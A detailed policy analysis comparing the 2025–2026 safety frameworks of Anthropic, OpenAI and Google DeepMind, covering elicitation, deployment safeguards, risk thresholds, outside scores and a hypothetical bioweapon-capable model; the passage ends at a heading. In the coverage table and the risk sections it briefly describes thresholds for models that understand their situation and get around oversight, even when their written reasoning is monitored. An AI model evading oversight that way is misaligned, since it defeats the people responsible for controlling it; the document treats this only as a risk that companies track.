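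Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model, even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. Anthropic assumed that attackers might find jailbreaks or steal the weights, so it required tests on versions of the model without the safety training that could hide an ability. At a minimum, testers had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

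OpenAI is about as specific. It says it tests models at their most capable settings, with the best scaffolding available and a "negligible rate" of safety refusals. It also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may eventually get the model to do. Google DeepMind says only that it seeks to give the model "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations".

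Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on fine-tuning. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse in question, which was more demanding than the basic fine-tuning that Anthropic later set as its minimum. In its second framework, OpenAI says it will tailor its methods to the access that attackers are likely to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it plans to release. Anthropic's minimum applied whether or not it planned to release the weights. If thieves stole the weights of a model that OpenAI had meant to keep private, they could fine-tune it in ways OpenAI might never have tested.

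That minimum was modest, though. It did not include training the model on biology or hacking, and Anthropic promised only to "consider" how much expert prompting or further fine-tuning might add. The minimum's main advantage is that an employee could tell if testers had skipped it. Anthropic admitted a lapse of this sort in 2024, when it said that some of its tests had left out basic techniques. A Google DeepMind employee would have trouble reporting the same lapse as a breach, because a colleague could reply that the scaffolding had been appropriate.

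### Safeguards before a release

Anthropic's lead in detail is clearest in its requirements for releasing a dangerous model. In version 2.2, Anthropic lists seven criteria for the ASL-3 deployment standard:

1. Map the ways in which an attacker could misuse the model.
2. Build several layers of defense.
3. Show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help.
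4. Show that the company can find and fix breaches promptly.
5. Specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remains acceptable.
6. Set criteria for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards.
7. Document how the model will meet the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

The last three should leave records that an auditor could ask to see. For example, if Anthropic gave a customer a less restricted model without first writing criteria for trusted users, it would clearly have broken its policy. The first four depend more on judgment. Two security experts could disagree about whether the same repair process was prompt enough.

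OpenAI describes a review process instead. Its staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which identifies how a release could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to those routes and assesses the remaining risk. If the Safety Advisory Group finds that the safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it can recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. Anthropic should have shown before launch that it can respond promptly to a jailbreak discovered afterward, while under OpenAI's framework much more depends on the contents of the report for that particular model.

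Google DeepMind also relies on a process in which staff develop safeguards and then argue that they are adequate. A model can qualify for release if the company judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk", which is nearly circular. Google DeepMind's first policy was more concrete. It described four levels of protection, one of which required staff to set a target for how well the safeguards should withstand attack, and to show that the safeguards met it before releasing the model. But the company called these levels illustrative, so it had not committed to them very firmly either.

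Anthropic's criteria make it harder to overlook an entire kind of safeguard. They are less helpful for deciding how much protection is enough, a decision all three companies leave largely to their own judgment.

### Which risks the policies cover

Anthropic's policy gave more detail than the other two, but about fewer risks. The table below compares the versions in METR's December edition: version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

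| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold | Research only | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Under investigation | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |
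| Models undermining human control | No separate threshold | Research only | Illustrative thresholds |

The most important gap in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic said it did not yet know what the threshold or the safeguards should be, and suggested that stronger protections might prove unnecessary if defenders could use the same abilities. OpenAI had already written two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it can automate either a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the higher one, Critical. Anthropic still has no cyber threshold, so an equally capable model there would not have crossed one.

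Google DeepMind covers the widest range. Its manipulation threshold applies to a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, to the point of causing severe harm. OpenAI also tracked persuasion until it rewrote its framework in April 2025. For models that might undermine human control, Google DeepMind describes two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. At the second level, the company could not rule out the danger even by monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

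These extra thresholds are tentative, and covering more risks has not made Google DeepMind's wording more precise. A model reaches the company's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Two experts who agree about everything the model can do could still disagree about how much harm to expect from it. But even a rough threshold for manipulation gives Google DeepMind a stated reason to test for it, and Anthropic's policy had no such threshold.

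All three companies set thresholds for automated AI research, but they define them differently. A model reached Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer working as their assistant would, relative to how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind's automation threshold requires a model that could replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities, at a similar cost. Replacing one junior employee is presumably easier than replacing any team, so Anthropic's threshold would probably apply earlier than Google DeepMind's.

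Google DeepMind also has a separate threshold for faster AI progress. In METR's first edition, the example for this threshold was a model that tripled the pace of improvements in algorithms. By December 2025, the threshold no longer included a number and referred instead to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

### Changes that the count misses

Between the first edition and the latest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind removed their numerical testing triggers. OpenAI also weakened its promise to fine-tune models for tests, and Google DeepMind dropped the threefold figure. But METR credits both companies with every element, because each still says something about when and how it tests and which abilities it considers dangerous.

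A regulator or an investor can use a count like this to find omissions, such as a company having written nothing about halting development, and to see how far the original three companies' approach has spread, but not to judge whether a provision has become vaguer or easier to satisfy. Under conditions for halting deployment, for example, METR quotes Anthropic's promise to withdraw a model in certain circumstances alongside OpenAI's rule that its leaders may accept the remaining risk. METR did not promise a ranking, since it describes its report as "descriptive, not prescriptive".

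The quotations are more useful than the count. They show that Anthropic's policy was the most specific overall at the end of 2025, though not in every area. Its testing schedule and deployment criteria were the most exact of the three. OpenAI's framework was about as specific on elicitation and much more specific on cyberattacks, while Google DeepMind's covered more risks in less precise terms. These are written promises, and a reader would need other evidence to know whether the companies kept them. METR has since gathered some of that evidence by reviewing Anthropic's own risk assessments with access to internal information.

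The comparison also went out of date when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy, eleven weeks after METR published its 9 December 2025 edition. Anyone relying on that edition today would wrongly think Anthropic still has a fourfold testing trigger and a unilateral pause commitment.

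## Studies that score the policies or test what they permit

METR compared the companies' wording without ranking it. Other researchers have graded the policies on scales detailed enough to show when a promise has become vaguer as well as when it has been removed.

### A rubric for grading

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They did not grade any real policies, and the sample grades in their paper are for five invented ones.

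The criteria fall into three groups. Effectiveness is whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence is whether the company will follow it, which depends on how hard the commitments are to meet, who is responsible for them and whether those people have enough money and independence. Assurance is whether outsiders can check the other two. A company could therefore get an A for effectiveness and an F for adherence.

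Detail counts mainly under assurance, where the rubric requires commitments to be as short as possible but still complete enough for a third party to implement the policy independently.

Alaga and colleagues advised against a single overall grade because good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a plan that would not work. For anyone who still wanted one, they suggested multiplying the scores for the three groups, so that one very low score would greatly lower the result. Their formula gives each group a weight, but the weights would not change the ranking. Doubling the weight on adherence, for example, would double every company's result.

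### Sixty-five criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave an overall score to each of the twelve published policies. SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the study, had released ratings on 65 criteria that July, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The study's criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

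For each criterion, a policy can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the policy never mentions the subject, 50% means it gives adequate information with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The researchers weighted the criteria and combined them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. They read only the policies and ignored research papers and reports on individual models, because larger companies publish more of those.

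The study appeared in December 2025, and the researchers revised it in March 2026. The revised scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Setting limits on risk and measuring it | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
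| Protections and monitoring | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic narrowly came first. It trailed OpenAI on two dimensions, which risks a company looks for and how much risk it will accept, but led on protections and, by a wider margin, on governance.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information with governments and peers | 90% | 10% |
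| Letting staff report breaches safely | 90% | 25% |
| A senior officer for risk | 75% | 0% |
| An oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% |
| Covering the risks known from research | 50% | 75% |
| Describing what safeguards must achieve | 50% | 75% |
| Justifying how testers draw out abilities | 75% | 90% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% |
| A standing committee that advises management | 10% | 90% |

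Anthropic also got a perfect score for how often it tests, because it was the only company to commit to testing both at a set time interval and after a set increase in computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored zero for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

Google DeepMind's total was low in large part because it scored below the median on governance. Stelling and colleagues deducted points because version 3.0 of its framework no longer named the company's three internal councils and weakened other wording. For example, the framework had said that safety cases "will be updated", but now said they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company did better on security, scoring 75% for describing how well it would protect a model's weights at each threshold, using levels from the research organization RAND. OpenAI scored 10% on the same measure.

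Even a policy that combined the best provision on each criterion from all twelve companies would have scored only 54%. Much of the shortfall comes from criteria that require numbers. For example, a company would score well on risk tolerance by promising to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. None of the twelve had done so. But a company could raise its score by publishing a figure that nobody can estimate reliably. The probability thresholds proposed for Anthropic's first policy had the same problem.

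### Whether longer policies score higher

Higher scores on the scale require more detail by definition. A policy needs "substantial detail" for 75% and "comprehensive detail" for 90%. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, partly because it described its security infrastructure over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards.

But length alone did not earn a policy a higher score. Anthropic's detailed policy scored 21% on setting limits and measuring risk, the same as Google DeepMind's much vaguer one. Detail counts only if it concerns one of the 65 items on the list. A company could therefore raise its score by writing a careful paragraph on each missing item, even if its staff did nothing differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing xAI, which released Grok 4 without an accompanying safety report even though its policy promised to share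 test results.

A policy can also get credit for including a number that doesn't make its rules much clearer. The study credits OpenAI in particular for its quantitative threshold for self-improvement, even though that threshold depends on the undefined term "generational".

The scores also poorly distinguish firm commitments from weak ones. On the criterion for halting development, four companies tied for the highest score at 50%. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if it could not provide the required protections, OpenAI to halting development at its Critical threshold, and Meta to stopping if its safeguards failed. xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Each policy had gaps that justified a middling score, but xAI's wording allowed it to keep its system running even under those risks, while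 Anthropic's required a pause if protections were missing.

### A lead of one point

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on the weight given to governance. OpenAI averages about 33% on the other three dimensions, and Anthropic about 29%. If those three share the remaining weight equally, Anthropic leads only when governance counts for more than about 19% of the total. The study gives governance 25%, but 15% would also be reasonable and would put OpenAI ahead.

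The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Multiplying the scores for the four dimensions, in the spirit of the 2024 rubric, puts OpenAI first because its scores are more even. Taking the fourth root to return to a percentage gives OpenAI about 33.0% and Anthropic 32.4%. Google DeepMind is well behind both under all these methods.

A different judgment on one criterion could also reverse the order. The criterion is whether a company justifies leaving certain risks out of its policy, and it carries 5% of the total weight. OpenAI scored 50% on it. The next score up, 75%, would have added 1.25 points to OpenAI's overall score and put it ahead of Anthropic.

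Different raters might easily disagree by one step. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two others reviewed the results and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it does not show how closely two people working separately would have agreed. Governance, the dimension that put Anthropic ahead, also had a different scorer from the other three, on which Anthropic trailed overall. OpenAI's score for setting limits and measuring risk rose from 25% to 28% between the two editions, although OpenAI had not changed its framework. The study supports putting Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of Google DeepMind, but it is not precise enough to rank the first two against each other.

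### Grades after Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the text that SaferAI had scored. Stelling and colleagues still score version 2.2 in their revision, but they note that version 3.0 dropped the unilateral pause commitment, and they praise Anthropic for explaining the change at length when other companies had weakened their policies without comment.

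Several of Anthropic's best marks depended on provisions that are no longer in the policy. It earned 100% for its testing schedule and 90% for sharing information, partly because it promised to notify the US government about more dangerous models. Its new Risk Reports and outside reviews of them would probably earn some of those points back. Anthropic led by one point, so it might not still come first on the same criteria. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the earlier figures are best read as a record of the 2025 policies.

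A panel that graded the companies' safety frameworks in 2026 put Anthropic first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade AI companies on six subjects twice a year. For safety frameworks, one of the six, it uses SaferAI's indicators but lets the experts choose their own weights. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for their frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, raised Anthropic to a B-, kept OpenAI at a C+ and lowered Google DeepMind to a C.

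Anthropic's grade therefore rose after it gave up the most demanding promise in its policy. The index's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse this retreat on pausing, and one reviewer complained of "moving goalpost". But the index also credited Anthropic with a "comparatively detailed safety framework" and with commitments to outside audits. A new expert had joined the panel, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so the one-step rise may not mean much. Still, it shows that a policy can become less stringent without losing marks for its overall quality.

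### What OpenAI's framework permits

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what each provision in version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets people do, rather than how well the framework covers its subject. The method comes from affordance theory, which studies how an object's design makes some actions easier and others harder.

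The researchers sort provisions by strength. Demands and refusals are the strongest, and nobody can work around them. Requests and provisions that encourage or discourage an action are weaker, and some provisions only allow an action. A sign at a railway station asking passengers to buy tickets is a request, because they can walk past it, while a locked gate is a demand. The researchers also ask whom each provision concerns. For OpenAI, they look at the chief executive (or a designee), the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

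| Provision in OpenAI's framework | Label |
|---|---|
| The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group | Requests that one person choose who evaluates risk |
| The chief executive can reject the group's recommendations | Allows |
| The chief executive can decide without the group | Allows the bypass, and refuses the group any power to block it |
| The board may reverse a decision | Requests intervention when necessary |

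Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework demands no tests and requests them for only a few risks. Of the 24 categories of AI risk in a list compiled at MIT, it requests some testing in three and some research in three more. They also found that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, the level below High in OpenAI's first framework, and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous models, especially if rivals have done so.

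The third finding is the strongest because it follows directly from the text. OpenAI says explicitly that the advisory group has no veto. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. The board's power to reverse a decision is a formal check, but Coggins and colleagues doubted the board's independence because the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led its safety committee. They cited the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, which does not establish who sat on it when they published in September 2025.

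The other two findings are weaker. The MIT list includes subjects such as biased answers, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems, while OpenAI wrote its framework for a narrow class of severe harms and handles some other risks elsewhere. Anthropic's policy would do no better against the same list. The claim that OpenAI's framework encourages deployment of Medium models rests on OpenAI's decision to drop the label because it had played no part in the company's decisions. Dropping the label removes an occasion for caution, but it would be fairer to say that the framework allows deployment than that it encourages it.

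One reason the researchers give for finding no demands in OpenAI's framework is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every company's policy, so no policy could pass, however strict its wording. They do find one refusal in the same file, the provision that stops the advisory group from blocking a decision. Treating the two differently is defensible, because the chief executive already runs the company and can ignore an adviser without any enforcement, but a duty placed on the chief executive needs somebody else to enforce it. The method can therefore help locate discretion within a policy, but the absence of demands cannot show that OpenAI's policy is looser than Anthropic's.

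### The same test on an Anthropic provision

Both companies had a competitor clause in 2025, so the two can be compared directly. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer built a model with dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

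On the scale that Coggins and colleagues used, the first part of the clause allows Anthropic to weaken its safeguards, and the second part requests an admission and a lobbying effort in return. Neither request is a demand, because the clause gives no outsider the power to stop Anthropic if it lowers the safeguards and then does little to persuade the government.

OpenAI's clause also allows it to adjust its safeguards after a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model. But OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

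OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's, though both would be labeled "allows". Suppose a rival released a dangerous model with filters that stopped half of all harmful requests. OpenAI could weaken its own filters but would still have to stop more than half. Anthropic's clause set no such minimum. It was based on the assumption that the added risk would be small, whereas OpenAI had to assess that risk. OpenAI would make the assessment itself, so this condition might not restrain it much, but the requirement to protect better than the rival would at least let outsiders compare the two companies' safeguards.

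## One dangerous model under the three policies of 2025

Scores and labels cover a policy's provisions one at a time. In a real decision, several provisions apply at once, and a broad exception in one can cancel a strict requirement in another. This section therefore follows a single hypothetical case through all three policies.

Suppose a company has finished training a model. In its tests, people with an ordinary science degree get much further toward making a biological weapon with the model than without it. The company needs four more months to build filters that reliably block this help while still answering harmless questions. It also needs four months to build security that would stop criminals from stealing the model's weights. A rival will release a similar model in two weeks. The company has also started training a larger successor, which has reached a tenth of the finished model's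 effective compute.

The policies in force at the end of 2025 were version 2.2 of Anthropic's, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Each needs rules on who declares that the model has crossed a threshold, what the company must do next, what it may do instead, who may accept the remaining risk and whether anyone can overrule that person.

### Anthropic's version 2.2

The model would cross CBRN-3, the threshold for significant help to people with basic technical training. To apply it, Anthropic compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same attacker could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The attacker has funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. This test is fairly precise, although Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make. Anthropic also keeps a confidential list of specific abilities that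 would trigger stronger protections, so outsiders can't check the whole threshold.

Staff write up the tests in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination". In this case they could hardly conclude that the model is well short of the threshold. The burden of proof would matter more if some volunteers improved a lot and others not at all, because Anthropic would still have to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

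The model now needs ASL-3 protections against both misuse and theft, and neither set is ready. Anthropic must notify the US government, check that the model is well short of the next threshold (CBRN-4), and "restrict model deployment and further scaling".

The restriction's impact depends mostly on interim measures. The two officers may approve substitutes that are "faster or simpler to implement", as long as they provide "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic's examples for misuse include blocking answers and switching to a weaker model for a particular subject. In the hypothetical case, engineers could make the model refuse every question about viruses. They might finish this filter in days, since most of the four months would go into making the full filter distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. The crude filter would annoy students and vaccine researchers,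 but it could be about as safe as the full one.

Version 2.2 therefore lets Anthropic make the model less useful to save time, but not less safe. Anthropic also promises to choose whichever safe enough measure changes customers' experience least. It can also give vetted customers a version of the model with fewer safeguards if other controls provide equivalent assurance.

All this relies on the officers to judge equivalence honestly. Staff must write Safeguards Reports for the full ASL-3 standard, addressing seven criteria for deployment and four for security, but interim measures only require the officers to approve them and share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic does not specify what evidence would show that interim measures are as good as the full standard.

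Theft is the harder problem. Anthropic's example of an interim measure is to store the weights on an isolated network that serves no other purpose. That would work for a model nobody was using, but a public launch normally requires copies of the weights on many servers. The launch would probably have to wait unless Anthropic could run the whole service inside the protected network.

If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic must withdraw a model that customers are already using and replace it with a weaker one. If the problem is security, Anthropic "will delete model weights". Withholding the model from release isn't enough, because thieves could still steal it from an ordinary server. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind promised anything comparable.

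Deleting a model would be such a large loss that it might distort the officers' decision about whether to do it. They would have to destroy a finished model just before a rival launched a similar one, or conclude that some isolated network was good enough. Most executives would look hard for such a network. Anthropic apparently expected them to find one, since it wrote that these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

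Anthropic may keep training the successor until it matches the finished model, which Anthropic defines as equal effective compute. Training must then pause until the ASL-3 security standard is in place, whether or not the misuse filters are ready. If the successor caught up after six weeks, training would stop for about eleven weeks.

It is unclear whether interim measures would shorten that pause, because the passage on training mentions only the standard itself. An engineer might argue that training inside an isolated network already meets the standard. Anthropic lets the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolve unintentional ambiguities like this, and aims to clarify them in the policy's next version.

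The two officers decide whether the protections meet the ASL-3 standard, but no provision gives them a general power to accept a risk above it. The policy doesn't let anyone reverse their decision, though they must share it and the supporting reports with the board and the Trust before going ahead. *All the labs AI safety plans* lists the board among those who must sign off on a Capability Report, but version 2.2 requires only that the board receive the report.

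The board must approve any change to the policy. Officers who wanted to launch without equivalent protection would therefore have to break the policy, persuade the board to amend it, or rely on the competitor clause, which could apply even before the rival launches.

### OpenAI's version 2

Under OpenAI's framework, the model would be High. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that a model may have reached the threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a "holistic judgment" and can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or consultation with outside experts.

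The group would presumably declare the threshold crossed given results this clear. If the results were mixed, it could ask for more evidence, and OpenAI would not have to treat the model as High in the meantime. But OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, so it would lose less time if the group later found that the model had crossed it.

A High model needs security controls during development as well as safeguards before release. The filters are months away, so the Safety Advisory Group would probably find that the safeguards don't "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

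A limited release would be the obvious substitute. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a model is safe from misuse: users can't get dangerous help from it, monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or the people with access can be trusted. If only a few hundred vetted biologists had access, the company could rely mainly on the third argument while it finished the filters. Anthropic's rule for trusted users would have much the same result.

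Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifies exactly how good the filters must be for a public release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when version 2 came out, called the High standard "super vague" and found it unclear how much assurance would suffice. OpenAI lists possible evidence, such as the time it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but sets no pass marks and warns readers not to treat the list as a checklist. Anthropic requires that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get consistent help, which also lacks a pass mark but is somewhat easier to argue about than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

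OpenAI's framework gives much less detail about what happens if security is late. It lists the practices that High models require, including strict limits on access and staff on call around the clock. But it doesn't require OpenAI to stop training, or to isolate or delete a High model's weights, if those practices are missing. OpenAI could keep the finished model and continue with the successor for the whole four months. That would breach a requirement, but the framework sets no particular consequence for it.

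OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". "Residual risks" could mean only those that remain once the safeguards are good enough, since OpenAI also states that it does not deploy High models until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. The clause could also allow the chief executive to launch a model even if the safeguards are not good enough.

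The broad reading fits better with the chief executive's power to overrule or bypass the Safety Advisory Group. In the hypothetical case, the chief executive could approve a public launch in two weeks with unfinished filters, against the group's advice.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues quote this provision alongside Anthropic's "ultimate determination". They rightly argue that both preserve flexibility and give outsiders little basis for scrutinizing important decisions. But Anthropic's officers have to decide whether a filter is as good as the ASL-3 standard, while OpenAI's chief executive can admit that a filter falls short and launch the model anyway.

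The difference would matter if the documents leaked, though it may not matter much if nobody checks the answer. Anthropic officers who knowingly approved a weak filter as equivalent would have signed something false, while an OpenAI chief executive who openly accepted the same risk would have used a power that OpenAI's framework grants.

OpenAI has a stronger formal check above the chief executive. Its board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course, and the board's safety committee can demand reports. But OpenAI does not require the chief executive to inform the board before a particular launch, so directors might learn of the decision only after the model was public. They could then withdraw the model, but they couldn't retrieve any dangerous instructions that users had already obtained. Anthropic's directors would hear earlier but have no stated power to intervene.

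### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

The model is less certain to cross Google DeepMind's threshold. The company's only level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to actors with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The test results show that novices make progress, but someone must also estimate how much harm to expect, as with the company's cyber threshold. Google DeepMind does not name the person or committee that makes this judgment.

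Staff would probably start investigating earlier, when the model reached an alert threshold. They would assess how close it was to the critical level and prepare a response plan. Outside experts may take part "as needed".

If the model has reached the level, Google DeepMind may release it outside the company "only after the appropriate governance function determines the safety case" to be adequate. This requirement could delay the release, because staff might not be able to write a convincing safety case while the filters are unfinished.

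But Google DeepMind's staff can consider more than filters in a safety case, including how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what safeguards other public models have. They might propose a small private release, or they might wait for the rival to launch, since a public model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards would make Google DeepMind's own contribution to the risk look smaller. The governance function could therefore reject a case this week and accept it in three weeks, even if the filters haven't improved.

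Security leaves even more room for the policies to differ. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 on RAND's scale for this threshold, reasoning that the novices whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal its weights. But a skilled criminal group could steal and publish them, and novices could then download a copy. Google DeepMind warns that a leak could be "highly damaging". Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is more demanding here because it explicitly covers organized cybercrime groups. Google DeepMind raised its recommendation in 2026.

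Google DeepMind also doesn't have to reach level 2, because its framework includes the alternative "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Since matching a rival's security can be enough, Google DeepMind could cite a rival's poor security to justify leaving its own unfinished. Anthropic's interim measures had to match a standard in its own policy, however weak a rival's security was.

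The list of conditions begins with "if, for example", so Google DeepMind describes some circumstances in which it would consider the risk acceptable without ruling out others. The rule on safety cases is firmer, because "only after" excludes a release without approval, but there is no equally firm rule for security.

Nothing in Google DeepMind's text would stop work on the successor. For biological weapons, it requires deployment safeguards "only for external deployment, not further development". Development does depend on security, but the company can judge its own security adequate. Employees could also use the finished model without a safety case for its biological abilities.

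Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework were firmer about stopping. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, describes the original framework of May 2024 in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Under that framework, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add further protocols, if protections were not ready. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company wrote only that a response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. When METR looked for the company's conditions for halting deployment and development, it quoted the same passage about acceptable risk for both.

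The unnamed governance function therefore accepts the remaining risk when it accepts the safety case. Version 3.0 doesn't name anyone who can overrule this function or specify whether the chief executive can overrule a refusal. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the 2026 update still doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

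### What employees and the public would learn

A company is less likely to stretch a rule if other people will find out. Under Anthropic's policy, ordinary staff would get summaries of the Capability and Safeguards Reports, and a smaller group would get nearly complete copies. Anyone could report a breach anonymously, normally to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had helped make the decision. Anthropic promised that complaints about that officer could go to the board.

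OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on capability levels. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for a major deployment and, for a model beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards, but it can shorten or redact these disclosures. A chief executive who rejected the group's advice might therefore have to explain the launch in public, but would not necessarily have to mention the disagreement.

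Google DeepMind's text provides for less disclosure. If a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities. Once its governance function had accepted a safety case, it could argue that the risk was no longer unmitigated. Version 3.0 also has no reporting channel for employees who think the company has broken the framework.

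### The most extreme thresholds

Now suppose the model is far more dangerous and could help experts create a new pathogen that spreads easily and kills a large share of the people it infects. OpenAI would call this model Critical. Its policy requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The same rule applies to the most dangerous models in cybersecurity and self-improvement.

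Those three words are stricter than most of Anthropic's longer provisions. They also make compliance relatively easy to check, since employees can see whether a training run has stopped. OpenAI's definition of Critical may be open to dispute, but once the company accepts that a model is Critical, it's clear what it must do next.

The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, which could mean writing them down before building them. A separate rule requires adequate safeguards during development, so a written specification alone would not make further training acceptable. But the chief executive makes all final decisions, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the rule might change before it applied.

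Anthropic's nearest equivalent is CBRN-4. A model reaches this threshold if it can raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons program. Anthropic describes the threshold in more detail than OpenAI describes the pathogen in its own threshold. But Anthropic says only that it expects to require ASL-4 protections and plans to define them later. Its instructions on interim measures, withdrawal and deletion all refer to ASL-3.

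Anthropic's policy can still be read as requiring something close to a halt. The company promises to describe the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". Taken literally, this means Anthropic may not train a CBRN-4 model while ASL-4 remains undefined. But a company may discover what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic would then already have broken its promise, and the policy doesn't specify what it should do with the model.

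Anthropic had also recently dropped a commitment that would have made this less likely. Until March 2025, it had promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped the promise on the plausible grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. It committed instead to reviewing all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections, but this left no deadline for defining the next level's tests.

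Google DeepMind's framework has only one level for biological weapons, so the more dangerous model would go through the same process as the first. Its most demanding provision is for a model that can replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities. Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 for that model, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". External deployments of it and large internal ones need an approved safety case. The framework lists "Future work" as the mitigation for a model that could undermine human control even while the company monitors its written reasoning.

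OpenAI is therefore the strictest of the three for models this dangerous. All three companies were describing models they did not yet have. OpenAI handled that uncertainty by requiring a stop, while Anthropic mostly promised more detail later.

### Where Anthropic was stricter and where it was only longer

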